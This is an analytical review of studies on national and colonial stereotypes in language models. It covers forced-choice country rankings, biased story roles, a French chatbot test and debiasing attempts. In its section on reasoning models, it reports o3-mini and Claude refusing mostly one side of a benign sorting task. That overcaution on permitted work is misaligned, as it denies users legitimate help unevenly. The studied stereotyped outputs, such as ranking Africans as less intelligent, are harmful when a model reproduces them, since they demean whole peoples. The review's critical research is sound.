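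The team kept every pair of attributes that passed a significance test and had a lift of at least 2, which left 1,580 associations. They asked 247 people in Britain whether these reinforced harmful stereotypes, and about eight people rated each one. An association counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5. Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations, and these made up 15% of the total. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

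The raters judged several associations about places to be among the most harmful. The last two rows of this table show associations about class and gender for comparison.

| Attribute in the prompt | Overrepresented in the stories | Models (of 23) | Did raters think it common in reality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | Immigrant | 6 | Yes |
| From Oceania | Basic education | 4 | No |
| Low income | From sub-Saharan Africa | 3 | Yes |
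| From sub-Saharan Africa | Works in farming | 2 | Yes |
| From South-East Asia | Basic education | 1 | Yes |
| Basic education | From North Africa | 1 | Yes |
| Low income | Basic education | 23 | Yes |
| Non-binary | Works in the arts | 23 | Yes |

A handful of models produce associations about formerly colonised regions, while the associations that all 23 models share are about class and gender. The main finding, that every model produces harmful stereotypes, is therefore weaker evidence about the Global South than it first appears. The raters also thought most of these patterns were real. If they were right, the models may be repeating facts about who farms and who is poor, and the argument that this is harmful depends on how often the models include those facts in stories.

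However, the design could hide many stereotypes. The category "Sub-Saharan Africa" groups Hausa traders with Zulu miners, and "Oceania" groups Australians with Fijians. Caste isn't among the attributes. The ten languages include Arabic and Hindi but none from sub-Saharan Africa or South-East Asia. The British panel was 90% white, and Le Jeune and colleagues concede that it would miss stereotypes its members didn't know, so they treat their counts as minimums. But some counts could also be too high, since a Zambian panel might have accepted the link between sub-Saharan Africa and farming that the British panel condemned.

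Harmful associations varied greatly with the language of the prompt, and about half of a model's appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. In English, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. Models linked rural life with illiteracy almost only in languages that they associated with developing countries. They also tended to produce more harmful associations about minorities in the place that the language evoked. Testing only in English would miss most of this. In English, models also gave "Christian" unflattering associations, including a basic education. The researchers suspect that the word led models to write about working-class Latin Americans, in which case the results for religion include a stereotype about nationality.

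Forbidding stereotypes in the prompt reduced the number of harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters didn't. The team also asked the models to rate the associations. The ratings broadly agreed with those of the British panel (a correlation of 0.62), but the models rated stereotypes about income, education, religion and immigration as less serious than people did, and gender stereotypes as more serious. A company that relies on a model to check its stories for harm would therefore overlook some of the prejudices most relevant to migrants.

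### The French tests of August 2026

*Face aux algériens ou aux gitans* (Saliou, 2026) describes a video that the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted in August 2026, in which she typed two sentences into Google. Google's AI summary for "I am alone with an Italian" advised her to enjoy the Italian charm but trust her intuition if she felt unsafe. The second sentence of the summary for "I am alone with an Algerian" gave police numbers to call or text if she felt in danger. France ruled Algeria from 1830 to 1962, and Algerians are one of the largest immigrant groups in France.

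Saliou repeated the test on Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude with other groups. All three favoured the Western nationalities she tried and disfavoured several African ones, to varying degrees. All three also presented Roma as dangerous from the outset. This was the clearest similarity between the three, although most lists of the Global South leave out Roma because they have lived in Europe for centuries.

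Google replied on X on 20 August that the results "are not what they should be", according to Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026), and said that they varied with the wording and weren't specific to one group. By 26 August the same prompts produced general answers or requests for more context. Google may have weakened the association, or only changed the response to this particular phrase. Finding out would require new prompts, such as asking for advice on renting a room to an Algerian.

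The comedian's two sentences form a good minimal pair because only the nationality changes. But chatbots give different answers to the same question, and people share the worst ones, so the result could be a fluke. Journalists at several outlets got similar results, which makes that unlikely. Measuring how often chatbots give such answers would still require running each prompt dozens of times.

### Fair answers and longer reasoning

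Post-training has made blatant bias rarer in models' answers, but it may leave the underlying associations in place. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, looked for these associations in the steps that some models write out before answering. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time people as they sort words into categories. Someone who takes longer when women share a key with "career" than with "family" supposedly associates women with family automatically. Lee and Lai measured the models' reasoning in tokens instead of seconds.

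Each prompt listed the words for two groups and two categories, then gave a rule. The model had to link men to careers and women to family, or the reverse, and then sort a name such as "Steve". The rule determines the correct answer in both cases, so the test compares how many tokens the model uses to reach it. In Lee and Lai's example, the model used 64 tokens under the stereotyped rule and 192 under the reversed one. They ran ten such tests with 20 wordings each, making 12,920 requests to each of the three commercial models.

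OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the rule went against the usual association. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B showed the same pattern on most tests, though the effects were smaller for DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite on race and gender, using more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype. Its reasoning often identified the exercise, and the abbreviation "IAT" appeared in about 16% of its reasoning. It also refused 21% of the requests, mostly those with the stereotyped rule. o3-mini refused only 6%, but 85% of its refusals came when the rule went against the stereotype. This is worrying in a safety measure because it blocks the less prejudiced sentence more often.

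The extra tokens are much harder to interpret. All five models also needed more tokens to pair insects with pleasant words and flowers with unpleasant ones, so the increase may reflect the difficulty of applying an unusual rule rather than prejudice. None of the ten tests covers nationality or caste. The race tests use names typical of white and Black Americans, so extending the results to Algerians or Dalits is a guess. The models date from 2025, and several generations have followed them.

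*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that turning on reasoning reduced bias in models' answers by up to 91% in some settings, though the effect varied by model and topic. This is consistent with Lee and Lai, because a model might need more reasoning steps to reach a counter-stereotypical answer, and taking those steps might make it reach that answer more often.

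### Whether the associations reach users

Users rarely ask a chatbot to sort "Steve" under "family" or to fill in the caste of a sewage cleaner. An association that appears only in such a test may never affect anyone, and a company could reasonably work on other problems instead. This objection is strong against the token counts, since users see the answer but often not the reasoning. It also applies to fill-in sentences, where the researcher has removed most of the harmless answers.

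Lee and Lai reply that hidden associations can affect decisions, citing Bai and colleagues (2025), who found that models' choices in a word-association test correlated with biased choices in decision tasks. Those tasks were also part of an experiment, so the same problem applies to them. Situations that the researcher didn't design provide better evidence.

When Dhiraj Singha, an Indian sociologist and a Dalit, used ChatGPT to polish a fellowship application, it changed his surname to Sharma. In the extract from Christopher's investigation that The Living Library reproduces, Singha concludes that the program "reaffirms who is normal or fit to write an academic cover letter". The error might only reflect that Sharma is a common name, but a program that replaces uncommon names with common ones would still tend to replace the names of people who rarely appear in its training data.

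In a larger study of real conversations, *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users described themselves, then had Meta's Llama 3.3 guess each person's country. The model did well overall but got about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis wrong, often guessing that they were American or British. In a sample of 600 of its explanations, the researchers found that it treated signs of technical skill, such as a Pakistani programmer's questions about code, as evidence that the user was a Westerner, and fluent English as evidence that the user was American.

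Even so, the researchers had asked for these guesses, so the users never saw them. Such guesses would do concrete harm if an advertiser used a similar model to profile customers, or if a chatbot adjusted its advice to the country it had inferred. There is no figure for how often stereotypes about nationality or caste appear in answers to ordinary requests, though AI companies hold the conversations that could be used to estimate it.

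## How models rank countries and peoples against each other

Unlike a stereotype, which associates a group with a trait, a ranking puts groups in order. Colonial rulers cared about the order because they used it to settle who should govern whom. Researchers can test whether a language model has learned such an order by asking it to compare every country with every other.

In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to compare places in 20.3 million English-language questions between March and May 2025. They chose this model because it cost about a twentieth as much as the larger GPT-4o. Published statistics exist for some of their 311 comparisons ("has the fastest-growing tech sector") but not for others ("has better vibes"), and a few are insulting ("has smellier people"). The places were 197 countries and territories, the states of Brazil and the United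 States, British and American cities, and neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro.

### How the audit scored places

A typical question was "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" The team asked about every pair in both orders because in early tests the model sometimes picked whichever country came first. Each of the 197 countries is paired with the 196 others, so comparing them all on one quality, such as safety, takes 197 × 196 = 38,612 questions.

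A country gains a point if the model picks it in both orders and loses a point if the model picks its rival in both. If the model answers "Finland" to both "Finland or Chad" and "Chad or Finland", Finland gets +1 and Chad gets −1. If it answers "Peru" to "Peru or Ghana" and "Ghana" to "Ghana or Peru", it has picked the first country named each time, and neither score changes. Final scores can range from −196 (lost every comparison) to 196 (won every comparison).

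The states, cities and neighbourhoods add another 26,716 questions per comparison, for a total of 65,328. Multiplying that by 311 gives 20.3 million, so the team apparently asked about each pair only once in each order. The large total reflects how many different things they asked about and doesn't make any single ranking more precise.

The scores also don't measure how strongly the model prefers one country. Kerche and colleagues used a very low "temperature" of 0.1, which reduces randomness in the model's answers and exaggerates any preference. At that setting, a model that leans only 60 to 40 towards Finland will pick Finland about 98% of the time. When the team repeated a question, they got the same answer 97% of the time. This suggests the procedure is reliable, but even mild preferences would produce stable answers at such a low temperature.

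### Who came top and bottom

In the ranking for "smarter", the top group included every high-income country, along with China, India and some other emerging economies. Most African countries were in the lowest group, with Chad last, and only Tunisia and South Africa ranked above the middle. Within Brazil, São Paulo, Minas Gerais and the Federal District scored highest. Amazonas and Maranhão, in the poorer north, where most people are mixed-race, Black or Indigenous, scored far lower.

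France ranked first for both "artsy" people and better bread. Much of Africa and the Arabian Peninsula ranked low on both, except Egypt, Nigeria and Ethiopia for art. China ranked only in the middle for art, despite thousands of years of painting and literature. Brunei and the Marshall Islands, the countries at the bottom of these two lists, have small populations. In the three big cities, the neighbourhoods ranked as having "more beautiful" people tended to be whiter and richer.

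Global South countries did rank well in some categories. Iran came first for poetry and Costa Rica for "better vibes", while Brazil and Nigeria scored highly for music.

### What forcing a choice does to the answers

In the audit, the researchers instructed the model to reply with only the name of a place, adding, "You have to pick one." But when they asked ChatGPT for the best country in the world through its ordinary interface, it gave a long answer that discussed several criteria. The audit therefore measures what the model does when it can't give its usual kind of answer, so it is a doubtful guide to what users see.

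Kerche and colleagues concede that their prompt suppresses nuance and may hide debiasing that works in normal use, but argue that programmers' access to the model is also a public product, so questions like theirs are part of how people use it. This is fair, since an app that recommends cities to live in may well need a single name. They also note that the countries in ChatGPT's hedged answer were all rich and mostly Western, so the hedging changed the tone more than the content. But this is one example, and "best country" suggests criteria such as income and life expectancy, on which rich countries lead.

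*Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some idea of how often models decline to choose when the prompt doesn't forbid it. The study tested ten models in mid-2024 on 100 prompts. One asked whether to interview a candidate from India or one from Britain when there was only time for one. GPT-4o declined to choose 42 times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75 times, even though the sample prompts mostly asked for a single word. GPT-3.5 declined only 5 times. The study counts every choice as biased, whichever region the model picks, so a model that always chose at random would get the worst possible score. The results are useful as a measure of hedging, but they don't show which regions the models favour.

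Even in the forced-choice audit, about 16% of country comparisons ended in ties or refusals. These were most common for questions about stupidity, ugliness, laziness and other personal traits, and least common for safety, corruption and political stability. Kerche and colleagues suspect that post-training taught the model to avoid judging individuals but not whole societies. That seems likely, but combining ties with refusals makes it harder to check, because a tie may mean that the model has no preference, while a refusal suggests that a developer trained it to decline. If post-training is responsible, its effect was uneven, since placing Chad last for smartness is much the same judgment as placing it first for stupidity.

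The preferences also weren't transitive. A model that ranks countries on one scale and prefers Kenya to Peru and Peru to Nepal should also prefer Kenya to Nepal. GPT-4o and every other model the team tested broke this rule. The team responded by asking about every pair instead of inferring the missing results, which makes the scores complete but doesn't mean the countries fall on a single scale. If Kenya beats Peru, Peru beats Nepal and Nepal beats Kenya, all three score zero among themselves, as if they had tied. A place in the middle of a ranking may therefore mean very little. The extremes are more trustworthy, since a country can only finish near the bottom by losing to almost every other country.

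The team also checked whether GPT-4o-mini behaves like GPT-4o by asking both which country is more LGBTQ+ friendly, and their choices differed by only 3%. This was the only question used for the check. Countries' laws on the subject are well known, so two models could easily agree on it and still disagree about countries' vibes.

### Five proposed biases

Kerche and colleagues explain their rankings with five biases.

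| Bias | What the model supposedly does | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Favours places with plenty of accessible text, mostly in English | France first for art and bread, much of Africa near the bottom |
| Pattern | Repeats words that often occur together, such as "smart" and "Finns" | Rich countries at the top for "smarter", Chad last |
| Averaging | Boils many sources down to one simple summary | Iran first for poetry, Western Sahara last for musicians |
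| Trope | Recycles familiar clichés | North Korea stingiest, Costa Rica with the best vibes |
| Proxy | Replaces a vague quality with something countable | The United States and Israel high for "entrepreneurial spirit", supposedly because of venture capital |

Most of these biases cannot be distinguished using the data. Pattern, averaging and trope bias all amount to repeating what people often write, and their examples overlap. The article lists beautiful Persian poetry and Nigerian music as clichés when it defines trope bias, then uses Iran's poetry and Nigeria's music as evidence for averaging. It also uses averaging to explain why Iran does well and Western Sahara does badly when both have little text, which makes the explanation hard to prove wrong.

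Availability and proxy bias are easier to test. If availability matters most, a country's rank should rise with the amount of text about it, whether or not that text is favourable. English-language news covers North Korea heavily and almost always unfavourably. North Korea ranked last for vibes, which suggests that the content of the text mattered more than the quantity, at least for that question. One could test for proxy bias by checking whether venture capital per head predicts the "entrepreneurial spirit" ranking better than national income does.

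Kerche and colleagues did not run such tests. They describe the typology as their own interpretation, say that the five biases overlap, and leave the statistical comparisons to future papers. Their audit is good evidence that GPT-4o-mini, when forced to choose, puts rich countries ahead on many questions, but much weaker evidence about why it does so.

### Ratings instead of choices

In an earlier study, *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) did run a statistical comparison. They gave five models the coordinates, address and surroundings of about 2,000 places around the world. The models rated each place from 0.0 to 9.9 on topics such as rainfall and infant mortality, and then on the likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic of its residents.

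The models' ratings of places on measurable topics closely followed the true order, with rank correlations of up to 0.89, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Their ratings of people, including ratings of their morality, followed infant survival, which the researchers used as a stand-in for living standards, with correlations of up to 0.70. The models gave the lowest ratings to people in Africa, parts of the Middle East and South Asia. As a control, the researchers asked about things that barely vary by place, such as residents' body temperature. The models' ratings hardly agreed with each other on those topics, so the question format didn't create the agreement about morality.

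A correlation shows the direction of a bias but not its size, so Manvi and colleagues combined three quantities:

bias = ρ × MAD × a²

Here ρ is the ratings' correlation with infant survival, MAD is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and a is the share of questions the model answered. Suppose a model's intelligence ratings have a correlation of 0.6 and lie one point from the mean on average. Its score is 0.6 × 1 × 1² = 0.6 if it answers every question, but only 0.6 × 1 × 0.5² = 0.15 if it refuses half of them.

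Gemini Pro averaged 0.54 over the five topics, Mixtral 8x7B 0.32, GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.19, GPT-4 Turbo 0.10 and Llama 2 70B 0.09. The models have broadly similar training text, so the sixfold difference between the highest and lowest scores suggests that developers' choices have a large effect.

GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of intelligence show how the two methods differ. It gave nearly every place the same rating, so its bias score on this topic was only 0.01. But the tiny differences in the probabilities behind those ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with infant survival. A user who saw the same rating for Chad and Finland would see no bias, but a forced choice between them could turn that tiny difference into a win for Finland almost every time. The map of "smarter" countries may therefore reflect a strong prejudice or a very slight one, and the audit's scores aren't enough to tell which.

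### What later studies found

*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on a task with more practical consequences. Each model decided, for a user in one of 193 countries, whether to accept money in exchange for a one-hour delay to an appointment. The offers ranged from $1 to $25, and the researchers calculated the amount at which the model switched from refusing to accepting. They then compared this amount with what the country's GDP per head would predict.

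| Continent | Average accepted payment | Countries above the GDP prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | $12.20 | 52% |
| North America | $9.30 | 41% |
| Oceania | $9.20 | 65% |
| Asia | $8.80 | 28% |
| South America | $8.70 | 24% |
| Africa | $7.50 | 53% |

All five models set the highest price on Europeans' time, and four set the lowest on Africans'. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, accepted an average of $1.10 for Africans' time and $6.30 for Europeans'. National income explains much of the low African figure, but the prices for Asians and South Americans were lower than their incomes would predict. Prices also depended on the wording of the prompt. With one version, Mistral Large 3 set the price at $25 for everyone.

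He et al. take no position on which payments would be fair. Hourly wages are lower in Malawi than in Switzerland, but an assistant that accepts a lower payment on a Malawian's behalf helps preserve that gap.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated part of the forced-choice audit with five models and 15 countries, seven from the Global North and eight from the Global South. They asked about two factual matters, democracy and life expectancy, and four matters of taste: vibes, beautiful people, cool people and interesting culture. The model made each choice either with no stated purpose or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog. The model could also reason briefly before choosing.

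On matters of taste, Mistral Small 4, Qwen3-30B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards the Global South. Claude preferred Nigeria to each of the other 14 countries for cool people, and India for interesting culture. All five models leaned further towards the South when writing a video blog and further towards the North when given no stated purpose. Kerche and colleagues asked their questions without stating a purpose.

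On matters of taste, Llama 3.3 70B ranked the average Southern country 2.68 places below the average Northern one when no purpose was stated, but only 0.67 places below in a video blog. When Trhlik and colleagues copied the original protocol, with no reasoning allowed, the gaps grew to 3.35 and 2.38. The original method therefore seems to produce a stronger lean toward Northern countries than a more natural method does.

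This is good evidence against a single, fixed ranking of countries inside every model. It is weaker evidence against the "smarter" map, because the new study had no question about intelligence, and the original audit had already found Southern countries doing well on vibes and music. Praise for Nigerian cool and Indian culture also fits a colonial ranking, since colonisers often credited the colonised with charm while reserving reason for themselves. On the two factual questions, Llama put every Northern country above every Southern one, whatever it was writing, but the facts largely justify that ranking.

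The ranking also changes with the question. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models favoured Western industrialised countries on credibility and resilience, and the pattern was similar for prompts in English, Russian and Chinese. When the task concerned breaches of international law, prominent military powers did worst, whether Western or not. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had models trade off lives in different countries, and GPT-4o valued American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. At around the same time, GPT-4o-mini, from the same family, ranked rich countries highest for intelligence. Models therefore do not favour the West on every question, but placing a higher value on Pakistani lives does not undo the harm of rating Pakistanis as less intelligent.

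### The claim that nobody can correct it

Kerche and colleagues call bias "an intrinsic feature of generative AI" and reject the idea that it is an anomaly developers could correct. Kerche and Graham (2026), in *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*, repeat the claim for the general public. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A language model reproduces the regularities in its training text.
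2. Unequal power, including colonial rule, decided which places produced and kept text, so the text favours rich Western places.
3. Better data, fairness metrics and post-training can reduce the effect or hide it, but cannot remove its cause.
4. So the bias is part of the technology.

The first two steps are plausible and have decent support. The argument depends mostly on the third, which the audit did not test. The team examined one family of models after post-training, without comparing it with an earlier stage or trying to correct anything. The refusals they found even suggest that post-training can change the answers.

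Whether the claim holds depends on what "intrinsic" means. It could mean that some trace of unequal history will always remain, which is almost certainly true of models, but also of encyclopedias and schoolteachers. A stronger reading is that models will keep ranking rich countries first whatever developers do, which experiments could contradict. Kerche and colleagues seem to hold a view between these two. They recommend paying to digitise neglected archives, giving local sources more weight and publishing results by region, but expect these steps to reduce the harm at best.

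In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) ask whether a general-purpose model could satisfy formal definitions of fairness developed for narrow systems, such as those that approve loans. One definition requires that the system never sees a sensitive attribute such as nationality. A bank can delete that column from a spreadsheet, but ordinary writing often mentions or implies nationality, and the meaning can depend on it. In their example, Alice had an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. Removing "Portugal" also removes the hint that she went to Brazil and spoke the language.

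Other definitions require equal treatment of groups, but what counts as equal depends on the task. A model should ignore an applicant's nationality when marking an essay but use it when giving visa advice. A developer who removed nationality to make the marking fair would ruin the visa advice. Two models that are each fair can also produce an unfair result when a system combines them.

This is a good argument against promising a model that is fair in every situation, but it doesn't imply that any particular unfairness must remain. A model doesn't need to rate Chadians as stupid to help a visa applicant, so a developer could remove that judgment without losing anything useful. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mathematical proof, that new definitions of fairness might avoid their objections, and that progress in specific contexts is possible.

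### Attempts to correct it

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), the newest study, had three models answer on a scale from 1 to 10 as 63 different personas, 100 times each. Bielik-11B, a regionally adapted model that Polish developers built on a French one, had the lowest overall bias. It gave low answers for Chinese personas and moderate ones for Slovaks and Americans, while Gemma 3 answered 7 for nearly everybody. One model out of three is weak evidence that regional adaptation helps, and Poland isn't in the Global South. Abu Dhabi's Falcon3-7B did poorly in Shahid's test of orientalist features, which suggests that regional adaptation doesn't help.

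Retraining an existing model can fail altogether. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) used a light form of fine-tuning to try to stop two small models from bringing a user's location into answers where it doesn't belong. Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed, and Qwen3-8B got worse. They infer that such changes can't eliminate biases from the original training text. One method tested on two small models is too little evidence for that conclusion, and unwanted local references aren't a ranking, but the study is the most direct support here for Kerche and colleagues' position.

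*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) is the most direct challenge to the view that models' preferences between countries come from training text alone. It measured how much seven families of models favoured different countries before and after post-training. The spread between countries grew in six of the seven families, and for Qwen it rose from 3.9 to 30.3 percentage points. Post-training made all three Western companies' models less favourable to China and three of the four Chinese companies' models more favourable to it. Training text alone shouldn't produce this difference between Western and Chinese developers.

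Part of the growth in these preferences after post-training may be an artefact, since models that haven't been post-trained follow instructions badly and may answer almost at random. The study also measures geopolitical favour, which is very different from judging who is smarter. Its results are hardly reassuring, because post-training made the preferences stronger. But if post-training can create a preference, different post-training could probably weaken it.

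Users can also try to correct a model by naming a culture in the prompt, for instance by telling it to answer as a Nigerian would. Researchers usually judge the result by comparing the model's survey answers with those of real people.

- *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) found that naming the country partly corrected a Western-leaning default. Prompts that a program had optimised often helped further, with large gains for many African, Asian and Latin American countries, but some countries remained badly off.
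- *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) found that naming the culture brought seven of eight models closer to real answers over six countries taken together. The United States had the best fit both before and after, and for one country the fit got 14% worse.
- *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) found that such prompts cut the total distance from American and Chinese answers by 18.7% in English but only 4.9% in Simplified Chinese, so the remedy worked worse in the language that many of the affected users speak.
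- *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that models gave answers closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese people, even when the models came from China. Changing the language or the persona had little effect.

These results show that users can adjust the default, but only up to a point and with drawbacks. A user has to know that the default is skewed and ask for something else. Naming a place can also bring in clichés. When Col and Chan gave Qwen3-8B a user profile from Kiribati and asked for a metaphor about time, it wrote about the tide in Kiribati. A model that answers surveys as Nigerians do might still rank Nigerians below Swedes, since the surveys don't measure how it ranks nationalities.

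Asking models to be fair may do even less. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) tested models on disputes between countries. One set of prompts, written in French, told them to answer as a Chinese patriot. GPT-4o-mini sided with China against Britain every time, with or without an added instruction to avoid bias. With the instruction, Llama 4 Maverick's share of pro-Chinese answers fell from 84% to 74%. This is a hard test because the persona conflicts with the request for fairness.

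The evidence contradicts the strong version of the claim, because the direction and size of the preferences vary with the developer, the post-training and the task more than an intrinsic feature should. The weaker version still holds, since no method removed the bias completely. Defenders of the strong version can still argue that post-training only hides the old associations, and Lee and Lai's findings about extra reasoning on counter-stereotypical answers make that somewhat plausible. Settling the matter would require training a model to stop ranking peoples by intelligence, then repeating the audit in several contexts and checking the probabilities behind the answers, which none of these studies did.

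## Subordinate roles and rescue in generated stories

A story can implicitly rank people by having some characters make the decisions while others have the problems. In a GPT-4 story that Nguyen and colleagues reproduce, an American cardiologist called Elizabeth Osborne is working at a makeshift clinic in rural Guatemala when a young girl arrives with a failing heart. Osborne finds a faulty valve with a scanner she brought from the United States, improvises a treatment and saves the girl's life. The girl has no name and does nothing, and Osborne has all the knowledge, although the tone is sympathetic and the story contains no insults.

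To find this kind of demeaning portrayal, a researcher must check who acts and who receives help, not just how characters are described. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026) does this for older characters by checking who resolves the central conflict, because a story can describe a character flatteringly while leaving every decision to someone else. *Insidious by Design* (2026) similarly found South African characters whom models portrayed sympathetically but sorted along racial lines.

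Some stories also offer characters a better future only abroad. In a GPT-4.1 Nano story about Libya, Amira sells her family's olive grove so that her friend Sami can study medicine in Italy. Amira acts generously and by her own choice, but the only hope in the story lies in leaving Libya. A character from Belize called Luis has to fly to Canada for treatment that is "unavailable at home". Some Libyans and Belizeans do make such journeys, so the criticism is again about how often models tell this story and about whom.

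### Half a million stories about Americans

Most of the evidence on roles comes from stories that Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) generated for *Laissez-Faire Harms* between August and November 2023, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Their prompts cover 50 everyday situations: 15 at school, 15 at work and 20 between friends, siblings or romantic partners. Each situation has a neutral version and a "power-laden" version, in which one character is dominant and the other subordinate. For example, one neutral prompt asks for a story about an American doctor who works overtime in intensive care. In the power-laden version, an American doctor (dominant) provides critical care for a patient in need (subordinate). The five models each wrote 1,000 stories for each of the 100 prompts, for a total of 500,000, half of them power-laden.

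Shieh and his co-authors used names and pronouns to infer the characters' race, gender and sexual orientation, but did not examine nationality. They found that some minorities were hundreds or thousands of times more likely to appear in subordinate roles than in empowering ones. The school part of their collection is the same size as the set of 150,000 classroom stories in which Maria often struggled.

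Nguyen and colleagues reused the stories and found 26,774 that mention a country or nationality other than the United States. Most of these mentions concern food, languages, holidays or people whose names include a country's name, such as Michael Jordan. They therefore trained a version of GPT-4.1 Mini to identify which character, if any, each nationality describes. On 611 stories labelled by hand, 98% of the nationalities it assigned to subordinate characters were correct, compared with 59% for a plain word search.

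In the power-laden stories, 9,050 had at least one character with a non-US nationality. The subordinate character was non-US in 8,919 of these and the dominant character in 145, with 14 stories counted in both groups. The study's headline result is the ratio of the two, 8,919 / 145 = 61.5.

Italians made up 42% of the dominant characters, and all but two of them were teaching someone to cook Italian food. No dominant character had an African nationality. Among the subordinate characters, Mexicans were the most common (18.4%), followed by the French (12.4%) and Indians (12.2%). The ratio of 61.5 describes foreigners in general, including the French, so it does not show how much worse people from the Global South fare than Europeans.

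### The roles each country gets

To make that comparison, Nguyen and colleagues looked at which roles the models gave to characters from each country. The 50 situations offer 150 roles, of which 50 are neutral, 50 dominant and 50 subordinate. For every country with more than fifteen characters, they calculated the share of its characters in each role. They then used a standard algorithm to group countries with similar shares.

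They measured the variety within each group by its entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of characters in each role, and the sum runs over all the roles. If every character from a group were a patient, the entropy would be 0 bits. Two equally common roles give 1 bit, four give 2 bits, and all 150 would give 7.23 bits. An entropy of 2.90 bits therefore means as much variety as about seven equally common roles (2^2.90). The last column of this table converts each entropy to its equivalent number of roles.

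| Countries | Most common role | Share | Entropy (bits) | Equally common roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, Pakistan, Russia, Ukraine | New employee with an American software developer as mentor | 59.3% | 2.75 | 7 |
| Guatemala, Haiti, Honduras, Kenya, Nepal, Nigeria, Peru, Syria | Patient in need of an American doctor | 57.5% | 2.90 | 7 |
| Afghanistan, Iraq, Philippines, Vietnam | Patient in need of an American nurse | 50.5% | 2.97 | 8 |
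| Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, Cuba, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom | Friend who learns a life skill from an American | 19.5% | 4.27 | 19 |
| China, Ecuador, Mexico, Romania, South Korea, Thailand, Venezuela | Pupil struggling in a foreign-language class | 17.7% | 4.66 | 25 |

Of the 23 Global South countries in the table, 14 are in the three groups with little variety, compared with two of the other 14 countries (Russia and Ukraine). However, the most varied group consists mostly of Global South countries, so models do not give everyone from the Global South a single role.

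Comparing the entropies is also partly circular, because the algorithm groups countries by the roles they have in common. Countries whose characters are mostly patients are therefore bound to end up together in a group with little variety. The list of countries in that group is more informative than its entropy. Most African countries are missing from the table because they had fewer than sixteen characters in half a million stories.

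The example stories differ in tone as well as in role. John, a software developer, mentors a shy Indian recruit called Raj and becomes his "American father", which is close to the colonial idea of adults in need of a guardian. When another John teaches his French friend Marie to play poker, she is still the one learning, but they are equals enjoying an evening together. In a third story, Juan, who has just moved from Mexico, struggles in Spanish class until the star pupil, an American called Sara, rescues him. The prompt asked only for a pupil struggling with a foreign language. Claude 2 chose both Spanish and a Mexican pupil, apparently because each fits the prompt separately, even though together they mean that Juan is struggling with his own language.

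Many of these plots arguably have a basis in fact. American nurses treated people in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan, and plenty of Indian programmers have had American managers. That could explain why the models paired these countries with these roles, but it's a poor explanation for Juan, and it doesn't explain why nearly 60% of the characters from India, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine have the same job.

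### How much of the ratio comes from the prompts

All 100 prompts describe the main character as American. A story about a Nigerian doctor would not follow the prompt, so a dominant character could count as foreign only with a mixed identity such as "Nigerian-American". The prompts don't specify the patient's nationality, so the model could choose any. This difference alone would produce a high ratio.

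The neutral stories help to show how high, because their characters are also American but don't have power over anyone. Non-US nationalities appear in:

- 210 of the 250,000 neutral stories, or 0.08%
- 145 dominant characters in 250,000 power-laden stories, or 0.06%
- 8,919 subordinate characters in the same power-laden stories, or 3.6%

Most of the 61.5 seems to come from the prompt's "American" label. Characters the prompt calls American seldom have a foreign background, whatever they are doing. If the models had been keeping foreigners out of powerful roles, the share of foreigners among dominant characters should be far below the share in neutral stories. It is only about a third lower, and the gap narrows further because some neutral stories have two American characters.

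The word "American" may also have led GPT-4 to set stories abroad, since someone writing for readers in the United States rarely calls a doctor "an American doctor" unless the doctor is in another country. GPT-4 placed Elizabeth Osborne in Guatemala and a nurse called Susan in a camp in Afghanistan, though the prompts mentioned neither country. Nguyen and colleagues describe the ratio as applying to "characters with immigrant identities", but the girl in Guatemala and the wounded Afghan child are in their home countries, while the Americans have travelled.

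To measure the ratio fairly, a prompt could omit the "American" label or attach it to the subordinate character, for example by asking for a star student who mentors a struggling American student. If the mentor were then rarely foreign, that would show a real bias in the models against putting foreigners in charge.

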